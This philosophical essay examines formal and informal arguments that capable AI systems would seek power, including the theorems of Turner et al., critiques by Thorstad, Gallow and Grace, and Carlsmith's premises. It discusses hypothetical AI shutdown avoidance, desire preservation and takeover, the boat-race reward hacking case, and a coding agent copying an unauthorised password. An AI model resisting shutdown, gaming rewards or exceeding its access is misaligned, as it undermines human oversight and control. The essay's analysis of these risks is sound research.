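Several researchers have tried to prove that capable agents would pursue resources or power. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide the universe into regions and define an agent's utility as the sum of its utilities for each region's final state. Resources from one region can make new actions possible in another. Suppose the agent doesn't care about one region, which might be the one where humans live. If it can extract resources there without a net loss, and those resources let it reach a strictly higher utility elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region.

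Their illustration is a universe made of bits. An agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent and the humans each have a region of two bits. The agent wants 1s in its own region, where both bits are 0, and doesn't care about the humans' region. If it leaves the humans alone, the best it can do is burn one of its own bits to flip the other, for a utility of 1. It burns both of the humans' bits instead, because that gives it enough energy to flip both of its own, for a utility of 2.

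A little concern for the humans wouldn't change this. If an intact human region is worth 0.6 to the agent, leaving it alone gives 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, which is less than 2. If the region is worth 1.5, leaving it alone gives 2.5, and the humans keep their bits. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that the agent takes resources whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose by changing the region.

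They use the model to answer people who think that a powerful AI would ignore us because there is so much energy elsewhere. An agent that can harvest sunlight in the asteroid belt still gains by harvesting it on Earth, unless doing so uses more resources than it provides. They also think trade would not protect us for long, because the agent will trade only while it gains more by trading than by taking what it wants.

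This comes close to the strong claim, since the human region ends up stripped. But most of that conclusion is built into the assumptions that the agent cares little about humans, that nobody can stop it, and that more resources always let it do strictly better. Under those assumptions, a person would rob the bank too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient, so the model indicates what a real system would do if it could work out how, but not whether it could work that out. They defend Catastrophic Goal Pursuit for one kind of agent, and the claim that many intelligent agents will be of that kind needs a separate argument.

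The theorem applies only when more resources strictly raise the utility an agent can attain, so it doesn't apply to Shah's twitching robot. The robot's utility function already gives the highest possible value to whatever its twitching leads to, and no amount of energy could improve on that.

### Eighteen orderings out of twenty-four

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2019) attach rewards to states and ask how many reward functions would make a given action the best one. They don't assume that resources are useful.

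For example, suppose a cart comes to a fork. One branch leads to an exit, where an engineer switches it off for good. The other leads to a corridor with three rooms, A, B and C, and the cart can go to any of them and stay there. It maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, so all that matters is where it ends up. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to rank the four end states:

| Best end state | Number of orderings | Best first move |
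|---|---|---|
| Exit | 6 | Exit |
| Room A | 6 | Corridor |
| Room B | 6 | Corridor |
| Room C | 6 | Corridor |

In 18 of the 24 orderings, the cart does best by avoiding the exit. With *n* rooms instead of three, the share is *n*/(*n* + 1), which approaches 1 as *n* grows.

Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense when they say that most reward functions favour keeping options open. They take any reward function, consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each action. If one action's options include a copy of the other's, at least as many of these functions favour it. Their original theorem guaranteed that action at least half of the functions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, raised the guarantee to three quarters for a toy environment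 much like the fork. It also suggested that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

The cart tends to avoid shutdown only when it plans far enough ahead to take the rooms' rewards into account. If it considers only the reward of its next step, it compares the exit with the corridor itself, and each has the higher reward in half of all possible assignments.

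Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the best reward a system could get from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each end state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the exit has a power of 1/2. The corridor has a power of 3/4, which is the average of the highest of three random draws. Power in this sense means having good options, and other people are not part of the definition.

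The theorem therefore supports a version of Goal Pursuit in which, for most reward functions under this way of counting, an optimal far-sighted system avoids shutdown where it can. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such systems also tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They add that nobody yet formally understands when power-seeking policies disempower others.

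This result does not apply to the twitching robot either, though for a different reason. Some reward functions make twitching, or going straight to the exit, the best choice. The theorem implies only that such functions are in the minority, and an observer who builds a utility function to fit the robot's behaviour is deliberately picking an unusual one. Neither theorem contradicts Shah's point about coherence, because each depends on an added premise, one that resources are useful to the system and the other that its reward function is typical.

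### Counting sheep

Thorstad first objects that the theorem addresses a different step of the argument. If an AI system were trying to do something terrible, its tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why people couldn't just turn it off. But that tendency gives no reason to think the system would try to do such a thing. The cart that avoids the exit may drive to Room B and stay there forever. An agent that wants to save the whales also does better with more options, so it would seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense.

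His next objection supposes that the exit at the fork leads to Dreamland, a place the system can never leave. Dreamland contains many states, all harmless, such as different ways of counting sheep, and the system can move freely between them. If Dreamland has five states, there are now eight end states in total, and one of the five is the best in 5/8 of the orderings. The same reasoning that implied most carts would avoid the exit now implies that most would take it.

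A defender could accept this, but then engineers could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. The defender could instead say that no intelligent system would care which sheep it counted, so Dreamland is a single outcome. Thorstad sympathizes with this second answer, but it gives up the method of counting states. The same problem arose with Maurice, whose preferences were circular or not depending on how many kinds of evening at home there were. A defender can reasonably say that a running system has more *meaningfully* different futures than one in Dreamland, but that is a claim about which differences AI systems will care about, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

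The deepest objection is to the count's relevance to actual systems. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the road. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. If we reassign these four numbers in every possible way, a crime comes out best in 18 of the 24 cases, just as the corridor did for the cart. Nobody would infer that he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, or that there is a 75 percent chance that he will commit a crime. He got his values from his upbringing and his capacity to learn, neither of which works by reassigning numbers at random.

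Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that some permutations may be much more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they reply that reward functions without bad incentives may be hard to find, even for someone who is trying. This is a sensible reason to worry about Goal Pursuit, but how strong it is depends on how training goes wrong and how often, which we can't learn by counting permutations.

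### How far training goes wrong

Defenders can also argue that badly trained systems won't share Thorstad's scruples about disempowering humans. Designers often reward a stand-in for what they want, and a goal that works well in training may work badly elsewhere. Thorstad grants that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, but points out that the misalignment could be as minor as valuing green tea slightly too much. The third claim requires a system that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or that values something else so much that enough of it would outweigh disempowerment.

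Thorstad doubts that training will produce errors on this scale in systems that understand morality as well as language models do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that gives everybody tumours because this is the fastest way to find a cure for cancer. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused and explained why. He makes a similar point about a simple game-playing agent that had learned to collect keys instead of opening chests, since a language model can explain why that would be a mistake.

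Both points rest on models' answers, which, as with the forced choices between outcomes, are weak evidence of what a system would do. The language model that picked up useless keys in Arghal and colleagues' grids suggests that a system may keep a habit even when it can identify it as a mistake. But picking up useless keys is far from being willing to disempower humanity, and Thorstad is right that no known example of a goal going wrong in training comes close to that. The evidence he discusses neither supports nor refutes Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

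### An agent with random desires

Gallow asks what would follow if we knew nothing about a superintelligent agent's desires. The agent, Sia, is perfectly rational, and her desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Before the draw, no outcome is more likely to please her than any other, and learning how much she likes one outcome gives us no information about how much she likes the others. An outcome includes her actions as well as their results, because she might prefer to keep calculating the digits of π rather than stop to take humanity apart for its atoms.

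If Sia has only two options, each is equally likely to be the better one, whatever the options are. Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more options or faces a series of choices.

Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Her expected utility for a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of her utilities for each, so extremes tend to partly cancel out. If her utility for a guaranteed outcome has standard deviation σ, her expected utility for the coin toss has standard deviation σ/√2, or about 0.71σ. The guaranteed outcome is therefore more often the best of several options, and also more often the worst.

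She also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose new desires would make her choose prize *a*, while with her present ones she could choose either *a* or *b*. The possible outcomes are keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

Finally, she prefers choices that lead to further choices. Suppose she is offered four prizes, one a day, and taking one ends the game. She takes the first only if she likes it best of the four, so she waits three times out of four. The cart's fork works the same way, and Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues on this point.

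But a bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk its own survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Many plans begin with a round of roulette and only one begins with the safe option, so, other things being equal, she is much more likely to play. It also isn't clear that getting rid of humans would give her more choices, since other agents tend to force more decisions on her. Even if the bias makes an action more likely, that action may still be very unlikely. Someone who has to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either.

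Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. This result depends heavily on the assumption that Sia's desires for different outcomes are independent, where an outcome includes her own actions. If she cares only about how many paperclips there are in the end, two plans that produce the same number are equally good, and a plan that gets her more steel has an advantage over many others. Random desires of Gallow's sort almost never have this structure. If training gives AI systems desires about results and little interest in how they achieve them, his analysis underestimates how much they will converge on seeking things like survival and resources.

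### Which power, and for whom?

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replies to both critics with a model in which different routes can lead to the same outcome. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, although he doubts the argument that it must do so to avoid sure losses. The agent's utility function is again chosen at random. The random choice favors no outcome in advance, can produce almost any utility function, and doesn't leave the agent indifferent to everything. One situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers a wider range of lotteries over the outcomes.

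In the simplest case, the first situation offers every lottery that the second does, plus others. A random agent is then more likely to choose the first. If the first situation extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will even accept some small risk to get there. Survival usually counts as power in this sense, because a living agent could bring about whatever would happen after its death by doing nothing.

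Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial, since even birthday candles are useful if getting them means giving up nothing. Tarsney admits that his first results are elementary, but they show that agents would give up something for power, not just that they would accept it if they had to give up nothing.

Real choices usually involve giving up some options to get others, and Tarsney proves a result about such choices that limits his own side's argument. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One kind of power lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving equal chances of the other three. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth 0, while one that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the other three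 0.

| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants to rule out the outcome it hates, and the second wants to make the outcome it loves more likely. If we don't know which kind of agent we are dealing with, we can't say which choice is more likely. No complete ranking of situations by power, however we define power, can predict the choices of agents whose goals we know so little about.

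The difficulty shrinks if an agent has a real chance of *absolute* power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In the model, no situation is better than that for any expected utility maximizer, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is much more informative about AI systems that could plausibly overpower everyone else than about systems in a world like the present one, where many parties hold power and seeking more of it is risky.

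Thorstad's scruples are a partial exception. An agent might simply dislike seeking power, as most people dislike robbing banks. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it, so agents may still lean towards seeking it on balance. He leaves the full analysis for later work. Gallow points out that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely", and Tarsney replies that a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. This is true, but his theorems don't imply that figure when seeking power has downsides and may fail. He says a useful estimate would need well-motivated assumptions about the agent's utilities and those downsides.

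Tarsney claims to have found only a "grain of truth". He defends Goal Realization, and he defends Goal Pursuit in cases where one option clearly offers more power than another. He doesn't defend Catastrophic Goal Pursuit or argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. Power in his sense needn't come at anyone's expense. If a group of friends would all accept whatever pizza any one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Once they want different toppings and stop deferring to each other, one person's power limits another's.

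Even absolute power is less attractive than the model implies if outcomes include how the agent got it. Tarsney notes that such power may be impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough. For example, an agent that wanted humans to keep governing themselves without interruption couldn't achieve that by first seizing power over them.

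## Stating the risk argument with every premise explicit

Training on results, demand from customers and the usefulness of power each give some reason to expect dangerous AI. A defender could combine them into an argument that needs no coherence theorem, but only if all three concern the same kind of system. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that they do. ("X-risk" means existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential.) Her outline of the case has three parts:

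1. If people build superhuman AI systems, meaning ones somewhat more capable than the most capable human, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. The outcomes these systems want will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems will be able to take control of it.

Grace lists three reasons to expect goal-directedness: customers will pay for it, training may produce it by accident, and coherence arguments may imply that systems with a little of it will acquire more. The first two reasons don't depend on coherence arguments, so the case for expecting goal-directedness could hold without them.

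### Tidying a house by reflex

Grace's first objection is that these reasons may support different kinds of goal-directedness. The second part of the case depends on one kind, utility maximization, because a maximizer has reason to control anything that affects the outcome it wants. Suppose one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two become rivals if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

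However, a system can tend to bring about an outcome without taking every opportunity to do so. Grace uses the term *pseudo-agents* for machines that push towards particular goals but don't maximize a utility function. Perfect maximization would take too much computation, so every real goal-directed system is a pseudo-agent, including every human. Pseudo-agents range from systems like a thermostat to systems like one that keeps your room at 68 degrees by upgrading your house, paying for research and building a mining empire.

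*Weak pseudo-agents* make some outcome much more likely but behave even less like maximizers than humans do. They might, for example, never look for new ways to bring the outcome about. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house using a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could reliably leave the house tidy, but one shouldn't expect it to cope with an unfamiliar house, and it has no reflex that would lead it to improve itself.

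Customers might well prefer AI systems that are only moderately goal-directed. If a system close to a maximizer does terrible things when its goal is slightly wrong, a somewhat less extreme system will probably do mildly annoying things for the same reason, and people will pay less for it. Grace therefore expects the market to favour moderate systems. She imagines them behaving like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, who plans and studies the competition but doesn't invent technology to manipulate everybody's brains.

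Her second objection is that nobody knows how strong the forces towards goal-directedness are, or how much goal-directedness it would take to cause a disaster. A rock has too little and a perfect maximizer may have more than enough, but the danger could begin anywhere in between. Without estimates of both, we can't tell whether these forces will produce a dangerous system within ten years, or at all.

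The force towards coherence may not push steadily in one direction. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, so it decides to value them equally. It now prefers apples to bananas, prefers bananas to oranges, values oranges and pears equally, and prefers pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace guesses that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, but she doesn't know.

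These objections don't show that pseudo-agents are safe. Humans are pseudo-agents who have driven many species to extinction, and Grace herself thinks humans are enough like maximizers to be alarming.

### New routes to hard objectives

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective is achieved. This definition includes the tidying robot, and they leave utility maximization out of the argument. They agree that such a system can be harmless if its objective is easy, such as driving a car from one place to another.

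Jenner and Treutlein think the danger comes from hard objectives. If all of humanity cannot currently do something, a system that reliably does it must find a new way to do it. They expect most of these new ways to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. They also expect competition to make objectives harder. A party might win an election by using AI to place advertisements well, but once its opponents have a similar system, it needs one that can beat theirs.

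A system that does what nobody has done must, almost by definition, find a new way to do it. The claim that most new ways involve power is much stronger. For example, a proof of a theorem that no mathematician had managed to prove would be a new way to reach a hard objective, but its steps would be formulas, which don't involve power. The system might still seize extra computers to help it search for the proof. Jenner and Treutlein accept that safe ways exist, but say that people don't yet know how to make systems keep to them when objectives are hard enough. They admit that their view of which objectives are that hard rests on intuition rather than numbers.

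Nate Soares replied to Grace on Twitter that "narrow non-optimizers can exist but won't matter". He presumably meant that more strongly goal-directed systems will decide what happens. Another reader pointed out that the more groups build AI, the likelier it is that one of them builds a system with a zealous drive to control everything. This replaces Grace's claim about any given system with a claim about at least one system. That is easier to support, but a defender then has to explain why all the other systems, and the people who use them, couldn't stop that one.

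Grace also tests the argument by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, their goals aren't quite ours, and they seek power, but few people expect them to end humanity. Perhaps this is because they consist of humans, or because they aren't intelligent or coherent enough. If so, she says, the argument about AI should mention these differences. Jenner and Treutlein reply that a corporation has relatively few people, who are hard to coordinate, so it can't keep growing in ability as AI systems can. Their argument is therefore that developers will keep building more capable systems until some can overpower humanity, not that systems slightly more capable than one person could do so. Soares agrees that if humans could form superintelligent corporations, those would need the right values too.

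### Planning and strategic awareness

Other versions of the argument define their terms at the start. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as science, engineering, military strategy or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
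- *Strategic awareness*: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment.

He then argues from six premises about what will happen by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
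4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so he can multiply the probabilities. In 2021 the product was about 5 percent, the same as if each of the six premises had a probability of about 61 percent. By May 2022 his estimate was above 10 percent.

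Carlsmith says he aims to avoid relying on utility maximization, and none of his premises mentions coherence. Unlike Omohundro, he doesn't build goals into the definition of intelligence. By "more intelligent" he means better at things like planning, learning and communicating, not better at achieving objectives, so a system could be intelligent in his sense and have no objectives. He treats agentic planning as a separate property.

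The tidying robot lacks this property because it reacts without making plans. But a planner's objective need not last beyond its current task, since the fourth premise is satisfied if some situation leads the system to seek power. Lasting goals would make the fifth premise more plausible, because disempowerment has to be permanent, but Carlsmith doesn't strictly need them because he counts the combined effect of many systems.

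Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, builds on Carlsmith's argument, and her definition requires goal-directed systems to pursue goals consistently over long periods. She found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified objectives. For example, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle and hit targets instead of finishing the race, even though it repeatedly crashed and caught fire.

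Hadshar considered the formal arguments for power-seeking relatively strong, but in 2023 she found no convincing real-world example of an AI system seeking power. Perhaps the systems of the time weren't goal-directed enough. If so, their behaviour, good or bad, is weak evidence about systems with lasting goals, and a defender of the risk argument can't use this explanation to dismiss only the reassuring cases.

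Richard Ngo and Adam Bales give a version of the argument in "Deceit and Power", a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025). According to Thorstad, they call goals misaligned if those goals are "undesirable from a human perspective". They define instrumental convergence as only what Thorstad calls Goal Realization. Thorstad groups their argument with Carlsmith's, as an argument from the deployment of misaligned systems to the pursuit of power. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also present dangerous power-seeking as likely under certain assumptions.

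This version requires systems to have goals that can be good or bad for humans, not just behaviour that fits some utility function. In earlier work with other co-authors, Ngo was concerned with goals that a system represents internally and pursues beyond its training situations, especially long-term goals. Behaviour alone may not reveal such a goal. Hadshar describes an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. It may have had the goal of reaching the corner, or learned a habit of moving up and to the right.

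The statements that Thorstad quotes from Ngo and Bales don't mention coherence either, and Bales rejects the simple argument that agents that avoid exploitation will maximize expected utility. However, Thorstad warns that many arguments that AI systems will pursue power because it is useful assume that these systems optimize their goals, often in something like the expected utility sense. Someone can therefore leave coherence out of the stated premises and still rely on it when predicting that a system will do whatever best achieves its goals.

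### One definition in every premise

To see what the argument needs, suppose we combine Carlsmith's planning with Hadshar's persistence. A *lasting planner* is a system that makes plans using a model of the world and keeps working towards the same outcomes from one task to the next, whether or not anyone has asked it to. With this definition in place of "goal-directed", one version of the argument is:

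- *Training* (empirical claim): Some methods that make AI systems very capable also make them lasting planners.
- *Deployment* (forecast): Developers will use these methods, and will deploy some lasting planners that are capable enough to take power from humans.
- *Options* (theorem): If a lasting planner gains new options and loses none, the best result it can reach, judged by its own aims, doesn't get worse.
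- *Payoff* (forecast): For some of the lasting planners that developers deploy, having power over humans would change the best result they can reach, and the change would be larger than the cost of getting that power.
- *Action* (forecast): Some of the lasting planners with this payoff will recognize it and try to take power.
- *Control* (forecast): If they try, people will fail to stop them before humanity permanently loses power.

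Together, these premises imply that humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems. Each premise from *Payoff* to *Control* is about systems picked out by the one before it, and the argument would be invalid otherwise. For example, some boats are made of paper and some boats cross the Atlantic, but it doesn't follow that any paper boat crosses the Atlantic.

Only *Options* is a theorem, and its proof is very short. If a system's options are worth 3 and 7 to it, the best is worth 7. Adding an option worth 5 leaves the best at 7, and adding one worth 9 raises it to 9, but no addition can lower it. The theorem ensures that the change in *Payoff* is a gain, but it doesn't determine how large the gain is. It also doesn't account for how others react to a system that has more options. A country that builds missiles, for example, may be attacked for having them. Such reactions count against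 the gain in *Payoff*, as do the risk of failure and anything the system dislikes about taking power.

*Payoff* depends heavily on what the system wants. Suppose a lasting planner runs a warehouse. It values leaving humans in charge at 10, a failed attempt to take power at 0, and a successful one at V. If it weighs risks as an expected utility maximizer would, an attempt with a probability *p* of success is worthwhile only if

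*p* × V > 10.

If the system's goal is for every order to arrive on time, and power would prevent only a few late deliveries, V might be 12. The attempt then needs a probability of success above 10/12, or about 83 percent. If the goal is to ship as many parcels as possible, V might be 1,000, and a probability above 1 percent is enough.

Grace thinks that most human goals are more like the first case. She would like some good romance, but trying to control the universe would be an absurdly inefficient way to get it. AI systems may find it much easier to take power than she would, but *Options* does not establish whether it would be easy enough to be worthwhile for many of their goals.

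The warehouse calculation also assumes a particular attitude to risk. A lasting planner with a different attitude, or one that fails to take some of its opportunities, might not try to take power even when the calculation favours trying. Grace's force towards coherence could therefore support *Action*, if it is strong enough.

### The robot, the chess engine and the coding agent

The argument doesn't apply to the twitching robot, whatever utility function fits its behaviour, because the robot makes no plans and so isn't a lasting planner.

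A chess engine is a harder case because it does plan. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, gives the example of Deep Blue. Deep Blue's makers couldn't predict its moves, or they would have been as good at chess as it was. They did know that it would try to win, so attributing a goal to it was useful. But it aimed only to win the game it was playing and wouldn't have lost one game on purpose to win the next ten, so on that description it wasn't a lasting planner.

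If winning at chess counts as a single goal that lasted from game to game, the argument fails at *Action* instead. An engine whose model contains only a chessboard lacks what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, so it can't recognize that power over humans would help it.

A more worldly chess player might not seek power either. Grace points out that a person who cares most about winning the timed game in front of her shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. Jenner and Treutlein reply that AI systems may not need very long-term goals. If a system could take over the world within a year, a goal that covers only a few years might give it reason to do so. So how long-term a system's goals must be to give it reason to seek power depends partly on how quickly it could take over.

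The third case is a coding agent that spends two weeks rewriting an airline's booking software. It plans, tests its work and changes its approach when something fails. Suppose it also copies a password it isn't supposed to have so that it can keep working at night. Pursuing one outcome for two weeks doesn't yet make it a lasting planner, even if it fully understands what extra access lets it do, because everything it did served its current task.

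If the airline later had the agent answer customers' emails, and the agent used the password to undo other people's changes to its software, that would be some evidence that the agent had an aim that outlasted the original task.

Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, places current cases of AI misbehaviour in a grey area between unintentional harm and persistent harmful goals. In his view, nobody has yet shown that a model can acquire a lasting aim of weakening human control, as opposed to doing so only as a tactic in one situation. *Training* is a little less demanding, because a lasting planner might have the enduring aim of protecting its software and undermine human control only when that helps.

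### A weaker definition

We can make *Training* much easier to support by using Jenner and Treutlein's definition instead, under which a system is goal-directed if it reliably achieves some objective. If any objective counts, the twitching robot qualifies again, because it reliably twitches. So we should add that people must have set the objective. A twitching robot would still qualify if somebody wanted it to twitch, but most robots that twitch at random would not.

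The first four premises now become:

- *Training* (empirical claim): Some methods that make AI systems very capable also make them reliably achieve objectives that people set.
- *Deployment* (forecast): Developers will deploy some of these reliable systems, including ones capable enough to take power from humans.
- *Options* (theorem): If a reliable system gains new options and loses none, the best result it can reach, judged by its objective, doesn't get worse.
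- *Payoff* (forecast): For some of the reliable systems that developers deploy, having power over humans would make a better result possible.

*Training* is now hardly in doubt, since achieving the objectives people set is close to what "capable" means. Chess engines do this, and so does a coding agent that regularly finishes its projects. *Payoff* is also easier to accept, because it no longer mentions costs, and a reliable system need not have any attitude to them. The premise holds even for Grace's tidying robot, which could keep the house tidier if it had the power to stop the family from dropping their socks on the floor.

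But *Action* has become much harder to support:

- *Action* (forecast): Some of the reliable systems that power would help will try to take it.

The tidying robot won't try to control the family, because none of its reflexes involves doing so. It never looks for the best result, so we can't use *Options* to predict what it will do. The chess engine won't try to control people either, although it would win more often if it could order its opponents to resign. Lasting planners, by definition, make plans towards the outcomes they want, which gives *Action* some support that it lacks for systems that are only reliable.

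Jenner and Treutlein's argument about hard objectives could replace it. The premise would be that people will set objectives so hard that a system can reliably achieve them only by finding new plans, and that at least some of the plans it finds and carries out will involve taking power over humans. This is a forecast about which objectives people will choose and how systems will pursue them. It might be true even of a coding agent whose aims end with its only task, if the task were difficult enough and taking control of other people's computers made it easier. But a defender then has to explain why the loss of power would be permanent instead of ending with the task.

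A defender can use either version, or both, but she can't take *Training* from the weaker version and *Action* from the stronger one. For example, she can't point to a coding agent's finished projects as proof that it is goal-directed, and then say that a goal-directed system will resist shutdown because shutdown would ruin its long-term plans.

### Ripe tomatoes

Asking for definitions may seem pedantic, since people reason successfully with vague words every day. Nobody can say exactly how much planning makes something an agent. Grace also finds "control" and "power" vague, but guesses that further work could clear up such problems without endangering the argument. Carlsmith says that many worthwhile discussions use imprecise concepts, as his own does, but he encourages readers to watch for ways the imprecision might mislead them.

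A vague word is harmless in an argument as long as its meaning stays the same. A greengrocer who knows that ripe tomatoes bruise easily can decide to pack them in padded boxes, even though there is no exact moment at which a tomato becomes ripe. But suppose she judges that her tomatoes are ripe because they are red, when only soft ones bruise easily. If a grower has bred tomatoes that turn red while still hard, she will waste money on padding. A precise boundary for "ripe" wouldn't prevent this, because she uses the word to mean red when she sorts the tomatoes and soft when she predicts that they will bruise.

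People can disagree about whether a particular coding agent is goal-directed without weakening the risk argument. But if they count it as goal-directed because it finishes its projects, they then have to ask what a system that finishes its projects would do if it had the chance to take power over humans.
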